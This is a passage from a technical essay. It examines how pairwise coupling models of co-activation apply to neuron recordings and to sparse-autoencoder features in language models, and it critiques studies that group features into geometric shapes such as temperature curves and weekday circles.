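Slowly changing inputs can cause a similar ambiguity. In a simulation with such inputs, a neuron responded only to the previous time step, yet a model that used only the current step predicted the delayed averages with an $R^2$ of 0.996. Some SAE features also change slowly, so a coupling between two features on the same token could reflect a dependence on earlier text.

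### Reweighting the hippocampal recording

Safaai and Sabatini then tested the 1,485-neuron hippocampal recording that Lynn had released. The median neuron is on in 1.3% of windows, so its factor $1-2p_i$ is about 0.97.

They chose one output neuron and three inputs at a time and estimated the probability that the output was on for each of the eight input states. They called this a response table. Keeping the table fixed, they changed the assumed frequency q of each input state and calculated

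$$F_1(q) = \frac{S_0(q) - S_1(q)}{S_0(q) - S_{\text{sat}}(q)}.$$

$S_0$ is the output's entropy without knowledge of the inputs, $S_1$ is the entropy that remains under the best additive model, and $S_{\text{sat}}$ is the entropy that remains when the whole table is known. $F_1$ is thus the share of the available information that the additive model captures without interactions.

Across 776 tables, the median $F_1$ was 0.754 at the observed frequencies, 0.679 when the three inputs kept their activity rates but became independent, and 0.459 when all eight states were equally frequent. Of the 674 tables with an $F_1$ of at least 0.5 at the observed frequencies, 324 fell below 0.5 at equal frequencies. Noise doesn't explain this, because none of 13,480 simulated tables with truly additive responses did the same.

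These tables are not typical of the hippocampus, because Safaai and Sabatini deliberately chose inputs that were often active together with the output, which makes leakage more likely. In a second analysis, they paired inputs that often coincided with random outputs, and 259 of the 350 tables that passed the first threshold fell below it at equal frequencies. The effect was smaller in visual cortex, where the data allowed only two inputs per table. For responses to natural images, the median $F_1$ fell from 0.602 to 0.511.

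They also tested additivity directly, using a difference of log-odds that does not depend on input frequencies:

$$\Delta_{ij} = \ell(1,1) - \ell(1,0) - \ell(0,1) + \ell(0,0),$$

where ℓ is the log-odds of the output for given states of inputs i and j. It is zero for an additive rule. The largest such contrast in each table had a median of 2.44, compared with 0.44 in additive simulations, and 673 of the 674 tables exceeded their own noise threshold.

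This is not decisive, because a table with three inputs leaves out every other neuron. Even if the output were perfectly additive in a hundred inputs, averaging over 97 of them could make the remaining table non-additive. Safaai and Sabatini claim that a good additive fit cannot show that few neurons combine inputs non-additively, but they don't claim that their tables show how many do.

That narrower claim seems right. Lynn's defenders could reply that equal frequencies give a lot of weight to states the animal rarely produces. In the median table, the rarest state occurs 0.3% of the time but has 12.5% of the weight in the reweighted analysis. The more realistic control, which preserved activity rates, lowered the median only from 0.754 to 0.679. Lynn does not appear to have published a reply as of October 2026.

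In an artificial network, a researcher could settle such a question by looking up the rule. Fitting the conditional model to a ReLU unit and comparing the fitted weights with the real ones would show how much leakage to expect when the data are binary and most of the inputs are missing.

### Repeating an input exactly

Granot-Atedgi, Tkačik and colleagues (2013), in *Stimulus-dependent Maximum Entropy Models of Neural Population Codes*, showed salamander retinas the same ten-second flicker 726 times and modelled 100 ganglion cells with

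$$P(s \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\exp\Big(\sum_i h_i(x)\,s_i + \sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\,s_i s_j\Big).$$

The fields depend on the stimulus x but the couplings do not, so the couplings are meant to describe the dependence between cells that remains once the stimulus is known. Adding the couplings improved predictions of both single cells' firing and joint patterns. *A thesaurus for a neural population code* (2015) measures the same kind of dependence by calculating the multi-information separately for each stimulus.

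This model becomes trivial in a deterministic network. Let $f_i(x)$ be 1 if input x switches unit i on and 0 otherwise, and set $h_i(x) = \beta\,[2f_i(x) - 1]$. As β grows, the probability of the correct pattern goes to one for any finite couplings. The data therefore can't determine the couplings, and setting them all to zero works as well as any other finite values. The multi-information for each input is also zero.

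The couplings matter again if the fields are too simple. Granot-Atedgi and colleagues let each field depend on a single weighted sum of recent light intensities so that their model would apply to new stimuli. If we did the same for a hidden unit that depends on its input in a more complicated way, the couplings would make up for what the fields miss, so they would not be evidence of noise or of connections between units.

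Letting the fields depend only on the current token is a compromise that is more useful for language models. The couplings then describe how features vary together because of the preceding text. This requires a separate field for each feature and each kind of token, and many tokens are rare, so in practice one would probably restrict the model to common tokens.

### Designing the inputs

Since one run per input is enough, a researcher can use every run for a different input. Templates can remove correlations that are common in ordinary text. Suppose one feature is on for French and another for legal language, and in the original dataset each is on for 10% of texts and both are on for 5%. Their coupling is $\ln 17 \approx 2.83$. If the researcher writes equal numbers of French legal, French non-legal, English legal and English non-legal texts, the coupling should fall to zero. If it doesn't,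 at least one of the features responds to something other than its supposed property.

For images, the researcher can generate random pictures with the same means and covariances as photographs but no other structure. The weighted sums in the first layer are then exactly Gaussian, so the on/off patterns follow the thresholded Gaussian model. Comparing these patterns with those from real photographs would show how much of the higher-order dependence in the first layer comes from higher-order structure in the photographs.

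Existing data can often do the same job. To imitate a new distribution q, the researcher gives each sample x a weight $w(x) = q(x)/p(x)$, where p is its current frequency, and uses weighted means and pair averages in the fit. This reduces precision. Safaai and Sabatini use the standard measure of how many equally weighted samples the result is worth:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_t w_t\big)^2}{\sum_t w_t^2}.$$

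In the XOR example, suppose (1,1) makes up 1% of 100,000 samples. Making all four inputs equally frequent requires a weight of 25 on each (1,1) sample, which reduces $N_{\text{eff}}$ to about 14,500. If (1,1) never occurs, reweighting cannot add it, so the researcher has to generate it.

### Setting a unit by hand

The researcher can also overwrite a unit's activation during a run and see what changes. This is a much more direct test of influence than a coupling. Take two units in the same feedforward layer that are each on for 10% of inputs and both on for 5%. Observing that A is on raises the probability that B is on from 10% to 50%. Switching A on by hand leaves it at 10%:

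$$P(B \mid A = 1) = 0.5, \qquad P(B \mid \mathrm{do}(A = 1)) = 0.1.$$

The notation "do" means that the researcher sets the value instead of observing it. Both units take input only from the previous layer, which the intervention doesn't change. Setting one unit therefore cannot change the other, however strong their coupling is, though it can change units in later layers.

The same holds for hidden units or attention heads in one layer of a transformer, as long as the text stays fixed. When the model generates text, changing one unit can alter the next token, which then affects the whole layer when the model processes that token.

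Strengthening one SAE feature can change others because of how the SAE works, rather than because of the language model. If a researcher changes one entry of the list z and decodes the result, the other entries stay the same. But if the researcher adds the feature's direction to the layer's activations and runs the encoder again, other features may change because their encoder weights overlap with that direction. In a TopK SAE, the strengthened feature can also push another one out of the top k.

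### Comparing fits across inputs

To find out which couplings depend on the choice of inputs, a researcher can fit the same units on at least two input distributions, for example ordinary text and balanced templates:

1. Choose the units and thresholds before fitting, and use them for both distributions. Recalculating a median threshold for each would change what "on" means.
2. Fit a pairwise model to each distribution and compare the couplings one by one. Resampling whole texts gives the range of differences to expect from noise.
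3. Test each fit on held-out patterns from the other distribution.
4. Repeat the third step after refitting only the fields, with the couplings held fixed.

Let $M_A$ and $M_B$ be the pairwise models fitted to distributions A and B with unlimited data and no penalty. In the third step, using $M_A$ instead of $M_B$ to predict patterns from B lowers the average log-probability by exactly the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D(M_B \Vert M_A)$. This is because $\ln M_B - \ln M_A$ contains only single-unit and pair terms, whose averages are the same in B and in $M_B$. The loss therefore measures how much the two fitted models differ, even if neither fits well.

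In the French and legal example, applying the fit from the original dataset to the balanced texts loses 1.30 bits per text. Refitting the fields reduces the loss to 0.34 bits. So about three-quarters of the loss comes from the features being active more often in the balanced texts, and the rest from their coupling no longer applying. Without the fourth step, the couplings would look much less stable than they are.

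The same kind of model can also fit two input distributions well even when parameters fitted on one predict less well on the other. In the hippocampal tables, an additive model refitted at equal frequencies predicted the averages involving two inputs with an $R^2$ of 0.97, while the model fitted at the observed frequencies reached only 0.75 on the same test. Both numbers are worth reporting, because a refitted model tests whether a simple description exists for the new inputs and the original model tests whether the old description still works.

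A coupling that stays the same across very different inputs is more likely to reflect the weights, though two collections of text may share a correlation that neither was designed to remove. If the coupling changes, the change alone doesn't show which value is more relevant. For a network that never receives the input (1,1), the difference between XOR and OR doesn't affect its behavior. Balanced templates may also contain sentences unlike any in the training data, and on those sentences the features may no longer respond to the properties they were named after.

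Balancing the patterns of hidden units is riskier still, because many of the patterns may be impossible. In the earlier example of ten threshold units dividing the input plane, weighting all patterns equally would put at least 94% of the weight on patterns that no input can produce. It is safer to balance properties of the inputs, run the network, and accept whatever patterns result.

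## Using couplings to choose units of analysis

A single hidden unit is often too coarse a unit of analysis, since it may respond to several unrelated things, while a single SAE feature can be too fine. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a summary of the study by Bhalla and colleagues, gives temperature as an example. In Llama3.1-8B, one feature responds to cold weather and another to extreme heat. Both labels are accurate, but neither shows that the model arranges temperatures along a continuous line.

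In such cases the useful unit would be a group of features. Labels are an unreliable guide to the groups, and a dictionary of 32,768 features has about 537 million pairs, far too many to inspect. Bhalla and colleagues use couplings to find the groups instead. They assume that an activation is a sum of points from a few shapes,

$$x = \sum_{i \in S} m_i,$$

where S is the small set of concepts present and each $m_i$ is a point on a curve or surface that occupies only a few of the layer's dimensions. The activation for "It was 30 degrees on Monday" would then include a point on a line of temperatures and a point on a circle of weekdays. An SAE splits each shape into features but keeps no record of which features came from the same shape.

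### The procedure

The method has four steps:

1. Code each SAE feature as +1 if it is active on a token and −1 if it isn't.
2. Fit a pairwise model by penalised pseudo-likelihood. An extended form of the Bayesian information criterion sets the penalty, and it charges more for each coupling when there are more possible partners.
3. Take the absolute values of the couplings and divide the features into groups by Louvain community detection.
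4. Check whether each group's activations vary in only a few dimensions.

The Louvain method looks for groups with strong couplings inside them and weak ones between them. It scores a division of the features by its modularity,

$$Q = \frac{1}{2W}\sum_{i,j}\Big(|J_{ij}| - \frac{d_i d_j}{2W}\Big)\,\delta(g_i, g_j),$$

where $d_i$ is the sum of feature i's absolute couplings, 2W is the sum of all the $d_i$, and δ is 1 if i and j are in the same group and 0 otherwise. Each feature starts in a group of its own and moves wherever this raises Q most. When no move helps, the method treats each group as a single node and starts again.

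Modularity tends to merge small groups in large networks. Joining groups A and B raises Q whenever the total coupling between them exceeds $d_A d_B / 2W$. Suppose each feature's absolute couplings add up to 10, and A and B have ten features each. The threshold is about 2 in a dictionary of 512 features, but about 0.03 in one of 32,768, where one weak stray coupling can be enough to merge two unrelated concepts. A researcher can counter this by giving more weight to the subtracted term, but must then choose that weight.

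Louvain also puts every feature in exactly one group. A feature for numbers that end in 7 might help represent both years and ages, but Louvain can't put it in both the group for years and the group for ages.

In the last step, Bhalla and colleagues run principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most, on the features' activations and look for a sharp drop in variance after the first few directions. This seems risky when features split a shape into separate pieces. If twenty features each cover a twentieth of a circle without overlapping, and all have the same strength when active, their activations vary equally in 19 directions. The group would fail the check, even though the sum of the features' directions, weighted by their activations, traces a rough circle in two dimensions. Running PCA on that weighted sum would avoid the problem.

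### Reading the signs

Grouping ignores the signs of the couplings, but Bhalla and colleagues use them to describe how a group represents its shape:

| Name | How the features represent the shape | Expected couplings |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | A few features span it and are all on together | Mostly positive |
| Shattering | Many features each cover a separate part | Mostly negative |
| Dilution | Many features cover overlapping parts | Mixed |

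They summarise the signs within a group G by its signed cohesion, the average sign over all its pairs:

$$\rho(G) = \binom{|G|}{2}^{-1}\sum_{a<b \,\in\, G} \mathrm{sign}(J_{ab}).$$

A small group with ρ near +1 indicates capture, a large group with ρ near −1 indicates shattering, and a large group with an intermediate value indicates dilution.

This is a sensible reading if the sign depends only on how the features divide up the shape, but it also depends on how common the concept is. Suppose a temperature appears on 1% of tokens. Two features each cover a quarter of the temperature range, and they overlap on 1% of it. Among tokens with a temperature, the coupling between them is

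$$\ln\frac{0.01 \times 0.51}{0.24^2} \approx -2.4.$$

Over all tokens, the features are on together for 0.01%, each is on alone for 0.24%, and both are off for 99.51%. The coupling becomes

$$\ln\frac{0.0001 \times 0.9951}{0.0024^2} \approx +2.8.$$

Both features are off on almost all text, so one being active is strong evidence that a temperature is present, and this outweighs their tendency to exclude each other. The coupling over all text would be negative only if the overlap were less than about 0.06% of the range. The same two features could therefore look like shattering in a set of weather prompts and like capture in ordinary text.

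If the dictionary also includes a general feature that is on whenever a temperature appears, that feature can account for the shared presence of the two narrower ones, and their coupling over all text falls to −2.4. So the coupling's sign depends partly on what else the dictionary contains.

Too little data can also make shattering look like dilution. Suppose twenty features are arranged around a circle and each overlaps only with its two neighbours. Of the 190 pairs, 20 overlap and 170 never coincide. With plenty of data, the fit finds 20 positive and 170 negative couplings, so ρ is −0.79. If there is too little data to outweigh the penalty on the negative couplings, they stay at zero and ρ is +0.11.

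### A test with known shapes

Bhalla and colleagues first tried the method on artificial activations, where they knew the right answer. They made six versions of each of eight kinds of shape, such as circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips, and placed the 48 shapes at random orientations in a 128-dimensional space. Each sample was the sum of points from four randomly chosen shapes, plus a tiny amount of noise. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 features on two million samples, using nine values of k between 3 and 25.

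They measured capture by how well a few features could reconstruct each shape's contribution. Reconstruction was best near k = 4, but the couplings formed the clearest blocks, matching the true shapes, at a k of about 8 to 16. That range may reflect the number of coordinates a sample needs. The eight kinds of shape occupy 21 dimensions altogether, or 2.6 each on average, so a sample with four shapes needs about 10.5 coordinates. With a much smaller k, the shapes had to share features and the blocks were weak, while with a much larger k, many features covered the same regions and the blocks broke up.

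That breakdown matters because Bhalla and colleagues place real SAEs in the dilution regime. In Llama3.1-8B, the share of a concept's variance explained by its best features kept rising as features were added, well past the number of dimensions the concept occupies. The artificial test therefore suggests that the blocks are less clear in the regime where the method would have to work. For this reason, Bhalla and colleagues consider the dimension check necessary.

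The test also left out the main problem that couplings are meant to solve, which is separating features that represent one shape from features of different concepts that tend to appear in the same text. Bhalla and colleagues chose the four shapes in each sample uniformly at random, so no two shapes appeared together more often than chance. Grouping features by simple co-activation might have recovered the groups just as well.

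### A test on a language model

Bhalla and colleagues then tested the procedure on a BatchTopK SAE they had trained on layer 19 of Llama3.1-8B, with 32,768 features and an average of 64 active per token. The procedure found separate groups for temperature, colours and political bias, three of the nine concepts for which they had labelled data. They don't report whether it found the other six, which include years and days of the week.

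The procedure also found a group of features that nobody had been looking for. They respond to epistemic uncertainty in scientific writing, and their joint activity follows the degree of measurement error and imprecision. This is the best argument for the method, since a search based on labelled examples can only find concepts that someone has thought of. The group shows that the method can suggest hypotheses, but it is little evidence of how often they are good, because the paper doesn't report how many groups the procedure found or how many made sense.

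Shattered concepts would be especially hard to find in a dictionary this sparse. In a million tokens, two independent features of average frequency coincide about four times. If they exclude each other instead, adding their coupling to one feature's regression raises the log-likelihood by only about 3.8 nats. The extended Bayesian criterion, at the setting Bhalla and colleagues chose, normally charges

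$$\tfrac{1}{2}\ln M + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(N-1)$$

for each coupling, where M is the number of samples and N the number of features. That is 12 nats here, so the criterion would favour a coupling of zero. A pair that always coincided would gain about 14,000 nats. In the artificial test, exclusion was much easier to detect. With k = 10, two average features would coincide by chance about 380 times in a million samples.

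### Couplings and simple co-activation

Bhalla and colleagues compared couplings with four simpler measures of similarity: the cosine between the features' directions, the correlation between their activations, pointwise mutual information (the logarithm of how much more often two features coincide than expected by chance), and conditional co-activation (the probability that one feature is on given that the other is). For colours, days and temperature, they took the three features that best represented each concept and checked whether the similarity matrix showed three clear blocks.

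Couplings and conditional co-activation gave the clearest blocks, while cosine similarity and activation correlation failed. This doesn't show that couplings are better than co-activation, which requires only counting. The test is also very small, with nine features forming 36 pairs, and in only nine of those pairs do both features belong to the same concept. Colours, days and temperature are also quite different, and separating days from months, or temperature from rainfall, would be harder.

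The selection of these nine features may have put cosine similarity at a disadvantage. Elsewhere in the study, Bhalla and colleagues select a concept's features greedily, at each step taking the direction that explains the most remaining variance. If they chose these nine the same way, they would have favoured features whose directions differ, and cosine similarity works badly for such features.

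In theory, couplings should do better than conditional co-activation in some cases. Conditional co-activation is high with any feature that is almost always on, whereas the pairwise model accounts for how often that feature is on through its field. Couplings can also discount an association that passes through a third feature. And they can distinguish features that avoid each other from features that are unrelated, whereas conditional co-activation is close to zero for both when features are rare. But this last advantage applies mainly to shattering, and Bhalla and colleagues do not place real SAEs in that regime. Estimating negative couplings also takes a lot of data.

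The fit can discount a shared cause only if the dictionary includes a feature for it. Suppose 1% of tokens come from weather reports, and on those tokens a temperature feature and a rain feature are each on 30% of the time, independently. On all other tokens, both are off. The coupling between them is about 5.3, although they represent different things. If the fit includes a feature that is on for every weather-report token and no others, the coupling falls to zero. A feature that detects only some weather reports would remove only part of the coupling. A group of strongly coupled features may therefore share a topic instead of a shape.

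### What the theorem can support

The artificial test used TopK SAEs. An exact TopK rule makes some patterns impossible, so the theorem that links zero couplings to conditional independence doesn't apply. The blocks appeared anyway, so the method doesn't seem to depend on the theorem in practice.

BatchTopK lets the number of active features vary between inputs, but nearly all patterns in a full dictionary are still impossible. With a fixed threshold, each feature is on when a weighted sum of the layer's 4,096 numbers is large enough, so each feature has a flat boundary in the space of activations. The 32,768 boundaries divide this space into at most about $2^{17{,}812}$ regions, each with one pattern, while 32,768 features have $2^{32{,}768}$ patterns. The restriction is much less severe for a small subset of features, but then the features left out can act as unrecorded causes.

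So it matters which features went into the fit, but Bhalla and colleagues don't say whether they fitted all 32,768 or selected some first. If they chose features using labelled prompts about temperature and colours, finding groups for those topics would be less impressive. If they dropped rare features, they may have lost the narrowest pieces of some shapes.

They don't report held-out likelihood, a comparison of triplets or a fit to a second collection of text. The triplets could be informative even when an SAE represents a shape as compactly as possible. Two features can't cover a circle around the origin because SAE activations can't be negative, but three features 120 degrees apart can, with two active at a time. On any token, either none or exactly two of the three are on. This is the trio for which pairs capture just 58% of the multi-information when each feature is on for one token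 in 512. The couplings would still be positive and would probably put the three features in one group, but a pairwise model would describe their joint activity badly.

Bhalla and colleagues acknowledge that many features respond to more than one concept, which blurs the co-activation signal. They say that grouping features afterwards "should be read as a workaround, not a solution". Goodfire also doubts that this is the most efficient approach.

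### Grouping by direction or by document

An older approach groups features by the similarity of their directions. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues trained an SAE, clustered its decoder directions, and reconstructed a language model's activations using one cluster at a time. They then inspected the reconstructions for shapes and, in GPT-2, found circles on which days, months and years appear in order.

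They also tested the circles' effect on behaviour, which Bhalla and colleagues did not do for the groups their method found. In tasks that require adding days or months, moving the model's internal state along the circle changed its answer predictably. This is much stronger evidence that the network uses a shape than any statistic of its activations could provide.

Bhalla and colleagues object that features of one shape needn't point in similar directions. This should be less of a problem for grouping by direction when a dictionary divides the shape finely. Twelve features spaced evenly around a circle have a cosine of 0.87 with their neighbours, so a clustering method can group them all by linking neighbours. Four evenly spaced features have cosines of 0 or −1 with each other, so none are similar enough to link.

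In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) grouped SAE features by co-occurrence. They used 50,000 documents and an SAE with about 16,000 features from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b. Two features co-occurred if both were active somewhere in the same block of 256 tokens. They tried five measures of co-occurrence and formed the groups by spectral clustering, which uses the main directions of variation in the similarity matrix.

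With two groups, one was active mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. With three, the prose group split roughly into dialogue and scientific papers. The groups also matched the geometry of the decoder directions far better than chance, especially when the researchers measured co-occurrence by the phi coefficient, the ordinary correlation between two on/off variables. Three groups drawn from 16,000 features average over 5,000 features each, so they correspond to kinds of text and are much too large to represent a single concept such as temperature.

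Bhalla and colleagues found instead that cosine similarity failed, and the results may differ because of scale. Directions can separate broad categories such as code and prose even when they don't separate one small shape from another.

The longer window is also a simple way to find features that exclude each other on individual tokens. A weather forecast may mention −5 degrees in one sentence and 20 degrees in another. Features for cold and heat then have a positive association within the block, even if they are never on for the same token. The drawback is that features for rain and wind will be grouped with them. A short window may miss the pieces of a shattered shape, while a long one may add other features on the same topic, so it would be worth comparing the two.

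Li and colleagues question whether single SAE features are the most natural units, and suggest that different group sizes may suit different questions. An Anthropic study of line breaking, published in the Transformer Circuits Thread, supports a similar view. It describes a position in a line of text either by which features are active or by a point on a curve, and treats the two descriptions as equivalent. On this view, describing a group instead of its individual features may shorten an explanation without necessarily making it more accurate.

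### Learning the groups from the start

A more direct solution is to train a model whose basic units are already groups. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with the study by Bhalla and colleagues, does this with block-sparse featurizers, whose dictionaries consist of blocks of b directions each. In the simplest version, the encoder computes b numbers for every block, keeps the k blocks with the largest overall magnitude, and sets the rest to zero. The numbers inside an active block can be positive or negative, so two directions are enough to represent a circle.

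In terms of couplings, the directions in a block are on together by construction, so the on/off pattern takes far fewer bits to describe. Choosing 64 active features from 32,768 takes about 664 bits. If the same features come in 8,192 blocks of four, choosing 16 active blocks takes about 164 bits. However, the featurizer can't use combinations that include only part of a block, so it can reconstruct activations well only if the blocks suit the data.

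Fel and colleagues tested this on artificial sums of known shapes, much like those in the earlier study. They matched each shape to the block that best predicted its presence and measured how much of the shape's variance the block reconstructed. The three versions of their method scored between 0.93 and 0.97, compared with about 0.53 for a TopK SAE and 0.99 for the best possible result. They did not test groups of SAE features found through couplings. In Fel, Kowal and Byun's summary of the work, *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, the comparison uses as many of the SAE's best directions as a block contains. The coupling method can form larger groups, so we can't infer how well it would do from the SAE's score.

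In the vision model DINOv3, blocks of two to four directions gave the shortest description of the activations. When Fel and colleagues allowed 16 directions per block, the average block used only about three. In the older image classifier InceptionV1, a single block covered the full range of curve orientations that earlier researchers had found spread over many hidden units and SAE features.

The image results are impressive, but they don't show that blocks of this size suit language. Blocks also give every concept the same number of directions, and a block of the wrong size can group unrelated directions together. The coupling method lets group size vary and works on existing SAEs.

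Another approach describes activations as a collection of local regions. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) uses *mixtures of factor analyzers*, which give each region its own centre and a few directions of variation. Fel and colleagues point out that such a mixture treats each activation as coming from one region, with weights expressing uncertainty about which one. If an activation is a sum of several concepts, this is the wrong structure. The method scored about 0.38 on their artificial shapes, and its score rose to about 0.88 when they added the regions' contributions together.

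### What would show that a group is a better unit

A good group of features should stay together when the input text changes. To test this, the researcher could refit the model to the same features on a second input distribution and compare the two groupings by adjusted mutual information, the chance-corrected score that Li and colleagues used to compare clusterings. Comparing groupings from two halves of the first collection would show how much disagreement comes from limited data, and rerunning Louvain with the features in different orders would show how much comes from the clustering itself.

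Groups should also be more stable than features when the SAE changes, and there is some encouraging evidence for this. When Bhalla and colleagues compared different SAEs trained on the same layer, the feature directions matched only weakly, but the SAEs' activations agreed strongly on inputs from a known concept. So far, this comparison covers only concepts chosen in advance. If groups found through couplings are real units, groups from two SAEs should trace the same shape even if the groups have different numbers of features.

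Couplings also take more work to estimate than simpler measures of similarity, so they need to produce better groups to be worth using. A fair test would use the same features and the same number of groups, and would change only the measure of similarity. It should compare couplings with at least conditional co-activation on single tokens, the phi coefficient over longer blocks, and cosine similarity. The labelled concepts should include some that often appear together, such as temperature, rainfall and days of the week in weather reports, because couplings ought to have an advantage there. *MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for concepts with many values, includes both mixtures of factor analyzers and selected sets of SAE features, so it might be a convenient place to add coupling-based groups.

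The most important evidence would come from changing a group and observing how the model's behaviour changes. Bhalla and colleagues have done this for known concepts. They moved the activation for a sentence about temperature along the curve that PCA had found, and the model's most likely next word shifted smoothly through words such as "freezing", "cold" and "hot". Goodfire (2026) reports that following a curve changes behaviour more cleanly than moving along a straight line. But these interventions need labelled examples to locate the curve, so they test the shape of the curve rather than the group that the couplings produced.

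The uncertainty group would be a good candidate for a direct test. A researcher could take a sentence that reports a precise measurement and replace only the group's contribution to the activation with its contribution from a sentence about an imprecise measurement. If the group is a useful unit, the model should become more likely to mention error or doubt but still describe the measured substance in the same way. For comparison, the researcher should also make equally large changes to the group's strongest single feature, to a random group of equally active features, and to the group that simple co-activation finds.

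This would also help separate a shape from a topic. A group that mixes temperature with rain might be stable across two collections of news articles and predict its members well, but an attempt to change only the temperature would probably change the rain too.
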